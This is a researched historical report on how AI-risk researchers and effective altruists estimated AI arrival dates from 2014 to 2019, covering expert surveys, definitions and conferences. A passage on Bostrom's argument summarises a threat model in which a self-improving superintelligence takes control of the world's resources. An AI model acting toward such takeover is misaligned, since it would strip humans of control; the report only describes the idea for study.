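# How the AI safety and effective altruism community estimated AI timelines, 2014 to 2019

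## The people, the question and the words they used

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Between 2014 and 2019, a small community of philosophers, researchers and funders, many of them in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, tried to work out such timelines. They thought advanced AI might be dangerous and wanted to know how long the world had to prepare. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. Their estimates influenced their research, grants and career advice.

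In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that people would pretty obviously build an AI able to improve itself within one to ten decades. Aaronson saw no reason in principle why they couldn't, but thought "a few thousand years" was a more reasonable estimate. Luke Muehlhauser retold the exchange in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013) to show why the date matters for policy. Work on making AI safe should start now if AI is decades away, but other global problems come first if it is millennia away.

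The later debate covered a narrower range. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalled in 2025 that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant a real chance of extremely advanced AI within perhaps 10 or 20 years. She said people with "long timelines" replied that nothing indicated it would arrive in the next 30 years.

### The institutions

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University was the oldest academic institute doing this work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, and the university closed it in 2024. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), AI became a major focus after 2010, when one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk grew into *Superintelligence* (2014).

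Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, under another name, to speed up AI development. He then came to see advanced AI as a danger, and the institute, now in Berkeley, turned to technical research on making it safe. In 2024 it made public communication and policy change its top priority, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others set up the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in March 2014. FLI organised the conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017 where this community met the leaders of mainstream AI research. AI Impacts, a small project that MIRI helped to fund, collected surveys, old predictions and hardware prices as evidence on timelines. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, made AI risk a priority in 2016. 80,000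 Hours, named after the number of hours in a working life, advises people on careers that do good.

These bodies shared people as well as ideas. Katja Grace of AI Impacts was also affiliated with FHI, and Muehlhauser wrote about timelines first for MIRI and then for Open Philanthropy. His *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015) relied heavily on work by Grace and Paul Christiano at AI Impacts, which built on earlier work at FHI and MIRI. Agreement on a date between two of these institutions was therefore weaker evidence than it looked.

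### What AI could do in 2014

The excitement at the time was mostly about programs that recognise images and speech. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data, had begun to win contests in both. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave the figures that impressed Open Philanthropy. In the ImageNet contest, a program makes five guesses at what a photograph shows, and errs if all five are wrong. The best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. On a standard speech recognition test, the error rate fell from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015.

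Progress in games was more mixed. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but in 2014 the best human players of the board game Go were still better than any program. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates beginner-level play to before 1987 and top human play to 2017, so Go programs had by then spent more than 25 years between those levels. As late as October 2015, the most general game-playing system could not master all the games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s.

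Language was further behind. No program in 2014 could hold a long, sensible conversation or write working software on request. In mid-2016, machine learning researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gave AI a 50% chance of matching people at translating languages by 2024, writing a high-school essay by 2026 and driving a truck by 2027. Experts had not settled on neural networks as the way forward, either. In a 2012–13 survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), 48% of the experts who responded named cognitive science among the approaches likely to contribute most, and 40% named neural networks.

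### Five names for advanced AI

Forecasters used at least five terms for what they were waiting for, and the terms do not mean the same thing.

*Human-level AI* is the loosest term. AI Impacts (2014) defines it as AI that can reproduce roughly everything a human can do, and distinguishes two common uses. Human-level AI "at any cost" may be slow and very expensive, while human-level AI "at human cost" is as cheap as a person and so could replace workers. A machine that cost ten billion dollars a year to do one person's work might still be dangerous, but it would displace very few workers.

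Müller and Bostrom coined the term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) for their survey because "human-level" provoked resistance and words such as "singularity" would have tied the questionnaire to a particular camp. They defined an HLMI as a machine that matches or beats a typical human at most professions. One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they might have specified what they meant by "most".

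Muehlhauser tried to fill the gaps by defining HLMI as a machine that can perform 95% of the occupations on the US government's list as well as the median paid worker, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He added that the definition should vary with its purpose. A forecaster interested in jobs might require 70% of occupations at the cost of a human worker, while one who feared losing control of AI might consider only skills such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, regardless of cost.

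Grace and colleagues also used the term HLMI, but defined it more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did. Their HLMI exists when unaided machines can do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. As Grace and colleagues point out, this should arrive later than Müller and Bostrom's version, all else equal, so anyone comparing the two surveys has to allow for the difference.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually meant AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, but people proposed very different tests for it. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) lists several. In the coffee test, a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a test in which a robot has to enrol at a university, attend classes and earn a degree.

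Bostrom uses *superintelligence* to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The question of *takeoff* is how quickly AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it, which is separate from when AI would reach human level. The two are easy to confuse, partly because abilities develop unevenly. AI Impacts notes that a machine that has just reached human level at its weakest skill will already be far better than people at many others.

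Open Philanthropy introduced the term *transformative AI* for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky added a more concrete definition, which an AI can meet in any of three ways. It can do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that causes such a transition. It can do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs or account for over half its wages. Or it can cause the transition directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons. To illustrate the scale of such a transition, Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history. The changes after the industrial revolution were far larger than those from the Black Death or either world war.

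Whether a milestone has been reached can depend on the term used. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments better than any human team, but cannot load a dishwasher or change a bed. If its discoveries change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, it is transformative AI. It is not HLMI in Grace and colleagues' sense, because housework is among the tasks people do for pay. It probably fails Müller and Bostrom's test too, because a great many professions, such as nursing and plumbing, require manual skill. Whether it is AGI depends on whether the standard is performing "any intellectual task" or making a cup of coffee. A forecaster who expects machines to master science before housework can therefore consistently give transformative AI a much earlier date than HLMI.

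### Forecasts as probabilities

A forecaster who is unsure when a milestone will arrive can express that better by spreading probability over many years than by naming one. Adding up the probabilities from the present to a given year gives the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. This total starts near zero and can only rise, but it need not reach 100%, since the forecaster may think the milestone could never arrive. Surveys usually ask for the dates at which the total reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. If *T* is the unknown year of arrival, the 10% date is the year *t* for which P(*T* ≤ *t*) = 0.1, and the other two are defined the same way. The 50% date is also called the median date. A group's median date is the middle one of its members' 50% dates.

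Two forecasts can share a median and still disagree about almost everything else. Here are two invented ones from 2014, each with a median of 2050:

| Chance of arrival by | Wide forecast | Narrow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ██ 10% | about 0% |
| 2030 | ████ 20% | about 0% |
| 2040 | ███████ 35% | ██ 10% |
| 2050 | ██████████ 50% | ██████████ 50% |
| 2060 | ████████████ 60% | █████████████████ 85% |
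| 2080 | ███████████████ 75% | ███████████████████ 95% |

Both forecasters would answer "2050" if asked for a date, but the wide forecast has a 10% date of 2024 and the narrow one has a 10% date of 2040. That 16-year difference matters to anyone deciding when to start preparing. The wide forecast also leaves a 25% chance that the milestone has still not arrived by 2080, against 5% in the narrow one, so its earlier 10% date reflects greater uncertainty, not simply more optimism about AI. Two of the groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed differed in the same way. Both had a median date of 2050, but their 90% dates were 2070 and 2093.

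Most of the community's own forecasts spanned a wide range of dates. In his 2013 piece for MIRI, Muehlhauser argued that nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. The second limit implies a chance of more than 30% that AI arrives within a century, which is hard to reconcile with Aaronson's "few thousand years". Two years later Muehlhauser gave his own 70% range as 10 to 120 years, and admitted that if he forgot this answer and were asked again, he might well say 15 to 90 years.

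### Inside view and outside view

Forecasters can arrive at such a curve in two broad ways. One is to take the *inside view* and reason from the details of the case, such as what today's systems lack, which ideas might supply it and how long those ideas might take. Muehlhauser described a simple version, in which the forecaster lists the missing abilities (long-term memory, say, or planning at several levels) and guesses the shortest path to all of them. The other is to take the *outside view*, which sets most of the detail aside and looks at how similar cases went in the past. A forecaster might check whether AI researchers' earlier predictions came true, or look at how fast performance on some measure has been rising and work out when it will cross the human level if the trend continues.

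The outside view worked well for predicting progress in computer chess. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked participants, who knew the programs well, when a program would beat the human world champion. Of the 43 whose answers Muehlhauser reports, one named the right year, 1997. Thirteen guessed too early and 28 too late, including 11 who named 2010 or later. Forecasters who extended the trend in chess performance, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, came very close.

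Chess, however, had a measure that had risen steadily for two decades, and nobody had such a measure for general intelligence. A good trend can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" within reach. Programs later reached that strength, but ultra-intelligence did not follow. People using the outside view can also disagree about which past cases are similar. Failed predictions by AI researchers are a reason to expect a longer wait, while the agricultural and industrial revolutions, Karnofsky's comparison, show that the world has been transformed before. Most forecasters mixed the two views, and much of their disagreement was about how much weight to give each.

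The next sections cover the evidence these forecasters used, including Bostrom's book, conference polls, surveys, computing power and Open Philanthropy's 2016 judgment, and how they turned a probability into a reason to act. Later sections cover the game-playing breakthroughs, the biases that may have shortened the estimates and the decisions based on those estimates. The report then compares the forecasts with what had happened by December 2026.

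## How Bostrom's Superintelligence treated the arrival date

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the community's worries about AI to a wide public. Very little in the book depends on a date, though critics often treated it as a forecast. In the preface, Bostrom writes that his argument does not assume "we are on the threshold of a big breakthrough in artificial intelligence", or that anyone can predict such a breakthrough with precision. He thinks one is somewhat likely this century. His discussion of expert forecasts fills four of the book's 260 pages. Most of the rest concerns what would happen after machines reached human level, and whether people could control them.

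### Sixty years of missed predictions

People have expected machines with human-level general intelligence since the 1940s, and at first they often put the date about twenty years ahead. Bostrom notes in chapter 1 that the expected date has since moved back a year with every year that passed. His endnotes quote the AI pioneers Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1967 that most of the problem of creating AI would be solved within a generation.

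Bostrom suggests that forecasters often say twenty years because it is soon enough to get attention but far enough off for several unknown breakthroughs to happen first. A prediction of five or ten years is harder to defend, because most technologies that will matter that soon are already in limited use. Twenty years may also be roughly what remains of a forecaster's career, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong.

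Bostrom concludes from this record only that the pioneers underestimated how hard the problem was. He argues that we cannot infer from their mistake how hard it is or how much of it remains. In an endnote, he adds that researchers who know less about timelines than they think could predict dates that are too early or too late. One of the book's few dated forecasts turned out too late. Go programs had been improving by about one rank a year, and Bostrom calculated that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. They had reached that level by 2017.

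### The Müller and Bostrom survey

For current opinion, Bostrom relied mainly on the survey that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller carried out in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom approached about 550 people in four groups:

- PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised in Thessaloniki. Most were theorists, and many doubted claims of easy progress.
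- AGI: participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012. Most did technical work and wanted the field to return to the goal of general intelligence.
- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- TOP100: the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine. They were older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States.

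Most of the people surveyed received a personal link by email and up to two reminders. Members of the Greek association got the request through a mailing list. The questionnaire opened with a question about which research approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, to make people think about what building it would involve before they gave a date.

Respondents then had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" and name the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never". Next, they had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. Müller and Bostrom treated this as a question about superintelligence, although Bostrom's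 definition covers virtually all domains, not just most professions. The medians were as follows.

| Group | Replies | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
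| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| Combined | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

People usually quote the combined row, which depends heavily on the AGI group. That group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and its members had chosen to attend a conference about building general intelligence. Its 50% date, 2040, is also the combined 50% date, although the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The total of 170 also overstates the number of people who replied, because Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups once in each.

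The medians also don't show how widely the answers varied. The mean 50% date was 2081, four decades after the median, with a standard deviation of 153 years. Respondents could not name a year before 2012, but a few named years many centuries away. Another 28 respondents ticked "never" for the 90% date, and 7 did so for the 50% date. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages. Ranking them after every dated answer would probably have pushed the median 90% date beyond 2075.

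For the last question, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The whole sample gave an average of 18% to existential catastrophe and 13% to an outcome that was bad on balance. The most-cited researchers gave 8% and 13%.

#### The people who did not answer

Two-thirds of those invited never replied, and people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea had less reason to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI research for decades and was a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time".

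To check for non-response bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. The one from PT-AI gave dates later than that group's medians but earlier than its means. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI much sooner than their colleagues did, with a 50% date 25 years before the group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, though they warned that the sample was far too small for confidence. The evidence is even weaker than they suggested, because 25 of the 28 still did not answer, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire would most likely have been among them.

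#### Two sets of figures for the most-cited researchers

Published summaries give different dates for the TOP100 group. Muehlhauser's 2015 review gives 2024, 2050 and 2070, which match Müller and Bostrom's results. A table in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the notes for an online discussion of Bostrom's book, gives 2022, 2040 and 2075. Those are the medians for the combined sample, evidently copied into the wrong row. The error is largest for the 50% date, where it puts the most-cited researchers' estimate ten years too early. Open Philanthropy later used the survey as evidence, so the error could have had effects outside the reading group.

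### What Bostrom took from the survey

Bostrom reported the combined medians in his book, but he thought the chance that HLMI would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, was higher than 10%. His own 90% date therefore fell after 2100. He compared the survey with an interview of Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher and historian of the field, who gave 2030, 2050 and 2100 as his 10%, 50% and 90% dates. Bostrom thought Nilsson's view was fairly typical of the experts, though some confidently expected HLMI between 2020 and 2040 and others thought it would never come.

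Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, took the same position. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), he wrote that he and Bostrom both expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to. Two of the best-known people warning about superintelligence therefore had longer timelines than the experts they cited, which makes it harder to argue that they were worried only because they thought AI was close.

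Bostrom called his own conclusion from the surveys weak, because the samples were small, the respondents may not have been representative, and the opinions were unreliable in any case. Still, he thought it reasonable to give HLMI a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and some real chance of arriving much earlier or much later. He considered that enough to make the topic worth a closer look. Earlier in the chapter, he wrote that the risk would deserve the most serious study even if an intelligence explosion had only a moderately small probability.

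### What evolution can say about the date

Chapter 2 turns from opinions to the ways people might build a superintelligence. One argument there seems to imply a date. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec used versions of this reasoning to argue that human-level AI was feasible within the century. Moravec compared it to flight, which birds had shown was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

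Bostrom replies that engineers have matched evolution at flight and sonar but remain far behind it at self-repair and immune defence. Intelligence might belong with either group. At best, evolution's success puts an upper limit on how hard the problem is, and that limit could be well beyond what engineers can do now.

A more specific version is to rerun evolution on a computer, and Bostrom estimates how much computing power this would take. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has about 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, they have 10²⁴ neurons in total, which he multiplies by ten to allow for other animals. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 calculations per second. The most detailed models need about ten million times as many, and models that lump neurons together need far fewer. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must also run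 a billion times faster than real time.

Bostrom's total is between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second, though multiplying his inputs gives a lower end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 could do about 3 × 10¹⁶. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so another century at that rate would bring them to about 10³¹.

Bostrom does not take this as a reason to expect a very long wait. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of its selection went into other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Engineers who selected only for intelligence could avoid most of that waste, but Bostrom cannot say whether this would make the search a hundred thousand or 10²⁵ times more efficient. That range is so wide that the calculation is compatible with almost any date.

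#### The observation-selection problem

Bostrom and Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, had already examined a deeper difficulty in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012). They ask what we can learn from the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth, and describe two possible worlds. In one, intelligence evolves on most planets that have life, and in the other, it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both worlds, beings who ask how easily intelligence evolves will find that it evolved on their own planet, because otherwise they would not exist. Our own existence therefore does not show, by itself, that intelligence is easy to evolve.

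Even the forecast's upper limit could therefore be wrong. Bostrom imagines that intelligence arises on only one in 10³⁰ planets with simple life. Programmers who reran evolution might then need about 10³⁰ attempts to succeed once, and his estimate of the computing power required would be too low by thirty orders of magnitude.

Other evidence reduces the problem but does not remove it. If a trait related to intelligence evolved separately in several branches of life, luck is a poor explanation, since only our own branch had to have it for us to exist. The strength of this evidence depends on how observers should reason from their own existence, which is still disputed. The self-indication assumption favours theories that predict more observers, and so supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. Some philosophers object that this settles a factual question almost without looking at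 the facts. Under the main alternatives, Shulman and Bostrom find that the biological record still allows intelligence to be exceedingly hard to evolve, though it rules out many particular ways in which that could be true. They conclude that evolution should raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible, but they do not derive a date from it.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is a different route. A machine would scan a preserved brain in thin slices, software would reconstruct its network of neurons from the images, and a powerful computer would run the result. Researchers would need to understand how the brain's individual parts behave, but not how thinking works.

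Bostrom is more definite about the timing of whole brain emulation. He cites a technical roadmap that put the necessary technology around mid-century, with a wide margin of error, and says with some confidence that emulation will not succeed within about fifteen years, because several technologies it needs did not exist yet. Nobody had emulated even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has just 302 neurons. Biologists have had a complete map of the connections between those neurons since the mid-1980s, but the map does not give the strength of each connection or show which ones excite and which ones inhibit.

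Emulation would probably come with some warning. After the worm, researchers would move on to a honeybee, a mouse and a monkey before reaching a human, and these brains differ mostly in size. The exception is if scanners and computers were ready before the models of neurons worked, because an emulation could then go from useless to fully working when somebody fixed the last error.

For AI written from scratch, Bostrom gives no earliest date. Such AI depends more on ideas than on equipment, and he thinks it conceivable, though unlikely, that someone will soon have the right idea and write a self-improving program on an ordinary computer. Researchers might see no sign of success until they found the last missing piece. The experts disagreed about how much emulation mattered. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 46% of the AGI group named emulation among the most promising approaches, compared with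 none of the most-cited researchers.

### Arrival and takeoff

In Chapter 4, Bostrom discusses takeoff, which he treats separately from the arrival date. Someone could expect the first human-level machine to be a century away and still think that superintelligence would follow within a week.

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by length. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In a slow takeoff, governments could negotiate treaties and researchers could test one safety method after another. Most preparations made beforehand would become obsolete as better ones appeared. In a fast takeoff, nobody would have time to work anything out, so the outcome would depend on preparations already in place.

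Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff improbable. His reasoning starts from a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects the effort to grow as the machine approaches and passes human level, first because people invest more in a promising project and then because the machine can work on itself. Recalcitrance might also fall at that point. A program that ran on modest hardware could quickly get thousands of times more, and one that had just learned to read well could learn from whole libraries.

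In one worked example, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, where *I* is the system's ability. While only outsiders improve the system, with a constant effort *c*, its ability grows at the rate *cI*. He sets *c* so that ability doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in computing. When the system contributes effort equal to its own ability, the rate becomes (*c* + *I*)*I*. From the point where the system's effort matches that of the outsiders, ability doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in under 18 months.

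The example is only an illustration, and its result depends on recalcitrance continuing to fall above human level, which nobody had evidence for. But it shows why the arrival date matters so little to the argument. The equation measures time from the moment the system matches its outside helpers, so the result is the same whether that happens in 2030 or 2130.

The rest of the case for danger also doesn't depend on when AI arrives. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology outline of the book's argument, includes two premises that someone who expects AI in 2150 can accept: a superintelligence could take control of the world's resources, and high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.

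The survey results on takeoff were a bigger problem for Bostrom than the results on arrival. The most-cited researchers gave superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving within two years of HLMI and a 50% chance within thirty. Bostrom thought a quick transition was more likely than the respondents did, and he based this on his own reasoning about hardware and self-improvement.

The arrival date and the speed of takeoff are not completely independent. Bostrom points out that one missing insight might delay human-level AI for a long time. Once someone found it, the machine might go straight from below human level to far above it. A long delay would then not be reassuring, because computers would have kept getting faster in the meantime.

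#### How much the date still matters

In his World Economic Forum article, Muehlhauser argued for starting safety work now, even if AI might be many decades away, because the work itself would probably take several decades, as with climate change. If the work takes forty years and HLMI arrives in fifty, researchers can wait ten years before starting, and fewer if they are unsure of either number.

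If HLMI were a few thousand years away, as Aaronson had suggested, people could leave the problem to their distant descendants. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on there being a real chance that HLMI will arrive within the time that preparation would take, which is roughly what he concludes from the surveys.

Work done too early may also be of little use. Bostrom opens his book with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl. The few who stay behind to work out how to tame one find it exceedingly difficult without an owl to practise on. Muehlhauser also acknowledged that the technical problems might look less daunting after a few more decades of AI research. This objection is stronger if superintelligence arrives later, because today's methods are then less likely to resemble the ones that matter.

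### Etzioni's counter-survey

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He criticized the book because Bostrom's main data on the arrival of human-level AI came from opinion surveys, and he presented a survey of his own that he considered better.

AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* summarises how he did it. In March 2016, the field's main professional association, the AAAI, sent one anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, an honour for researchers with long records of important work. It quoted a definition of superintelligence by Bostrom and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41%:

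| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | None |
| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that 92.5% of the Fellows thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and so did not see it as a threat.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and they pointed out that Etzioni's method treated this answer as evidence that Russell was not worried. The method would also have counted Bostrom as not worried, since he thought the experts' dates were too early.

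Dafoe and Russell also noted that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. When Müller and Bostrom did, more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that HLMI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell argued that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day.

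Dafoe and Russell said the two surveys were entirely consistent, and on timing they mostly were. Etzioni's 25-year period ended in 2041. A researcher who gave human-level AI an even chance by 2050, the median for the most-cited group, would naturally choose "more than 25 years" for superintelligence. That researcher could also see a 15% or 20% chance of its coming sooner, but had no way to report this in answering Etzioni's question. His results therefore show very little about the early part of the Fellows' forecasts, the part that matters most to anyone deciding whether to prepare.

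The two surveys agree less closely on "never" answers. A quarter of the Fellows chose that option, compared with 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date. Etzioni asked about something harder to achieve, which may explain part of the difference. His sample also included nobody recruited at a conference on general intelligence, and it may have picked up some of the sceptics Müller and Bostrom missed. Neither survey was large enough to settle this, and AI Impacts ran a bigger one the same year.

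Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. In an interview with Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, he had already called dangerous AI a reasonable thing to think about on a scale of fifty or a hundred years, though not an urgent one. Bostrom and Muehlhauser could have accepted that time scale. They disagreed with Etzioni about whether preparation would take decades, and neither survey included a question about that.

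## Panels and attendee polls at Puerto Rico in 2015 and Asilomar in 2017

Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell all attended FLI's conference in Asilomar in January 2017, two months after their exchange. FLI had held an earlier conference in Puerto Rico in 2015, and it held a third in 2019. At the first two, guests discussed when human-level AI might arrive, and FLI polled them. Later writers cited the results as expert opinion, although FLI published very little about how it conducted the polls.

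### Puerto Rico, 2015

About 80 people met in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organising committee included the two people who wrote the leading AI textbook and the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI company in London. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Grace and Christiano were among the guests. According to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the meeting would be held under "Chatham House Rules" with no media. The usual Chatham House rule lets people repeat what they heard if they do not identify the speaker, but the institute's version required the speaker's permission to share any talk or statement.

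The organisers scheduled separate sessions on the arrival of human-level AI and on its consequences. In the Sunday morning session, "Creating human-level AI: how and when?", participants were to discuss whether it would happen, when, and whether through engineering, brain emulation or some other means. They were to leave machines' goals, ethics and everything that might happen afterwards until the four o'clock session. The morning speakers were Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dileep George of the AI start-up Vicarious, and Tom Mitchell, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, sat on the panel. He had given an overview talk with the same title the day before.

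Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke at the afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The panel included Yudkowsky, DeepMind's Shane Legg, the roboticist Murray Shanahan and the novelist Vernor Vinge. The panelists were to discuss the likely outcomes if an intelligence explosion happened and what people could do now to improve them, so a researcher who thought human-level AI was a century away could take part without giving up that view.

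FLI later posted slides from several speakers, including Sutton, George and Mitchell, but no record of the discussions. The poll is the only public evidence of what the guests as a group thought about AI timelines.

### Two medians for one poll

The organisers asked the AI researchers at Puerto Rico when human-level AI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2045, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, and some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) gives 2055 for his survey at the 2015 conference, according to a summary by the book-guide publisher Shortform. Tegmark helped to organise the conference, so both figures come from people who should have known the right one. Neither source explains the difference.

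The ten-year difference affects how the poll compares with other surveys. Müller and Bostrom's four groups had median dates between 2040 and 2050. A Puerto Rico median of 2045 would fall within that range, but a median of 2055 would mean that researchers at a conference about the dangers of AI expected human-level AI later than any of the four groups did.

A small change in who counts as an AI researcher could produce such a gap. If nine guests answered 2025, 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2055, 2070, 2100 and 2300, the median would be 2045. If the organisers then left out the two earliest answers because they came from economists, the median would be 2055. The real guests included economists, lawyers and philosophers, and FLI has not said how many people voted, how it decided who was an AI researcher, or whether they voted in secret.

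FHI ran a better survey at its own conference in 2011. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* (2014) gives the full question. Respondents were asked for 10%, 50% and 90% dates, assuming that no global catastrophe would halt progress, and could answer "never". The median 50% date was 2050, but a quarter of the answers were 2040 or earlier and a quarter were 2080 or later. The median 10% date was 2028, which someone deciding when to begin safety research could use. The published results from Puerto Rico include no comparable figure.

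FLI concluded from its poll only that the leading experts disagree and "we simply don't know". Either median is compatible with that conclusion, and even a small, unrepresentative sample can show that experts disagree. FLI added that safety research was worth starting anyway, and compared the research to home insurance.

### Asilomar, 2017

The second conference was twice as large, with about 160 guests, including Larry Page of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were among the sponsors. FLI again asked guests not to report who said what, but this time it published recordings of most sessions with the speakers' permission.

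The Asilomar meeting began with a workshop for researchers with FLI grants. Its panels, listed in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), included "Will we ever build human-level AI?" and one on whether self-improving AI would lead to a "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff". FLI again devoted a morning of the main conference, 7 January, to whether, when and how human-level AI would arrive, and added questions about the remaining obstacles and about making AI systems more robust. Hassabis, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, gave talks. Hassabis and LeCun then joined a panel with Etzioni, the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and three others. Yudkowsky says he also asked a panel at Asilomar what AI would be unable to do within two years.

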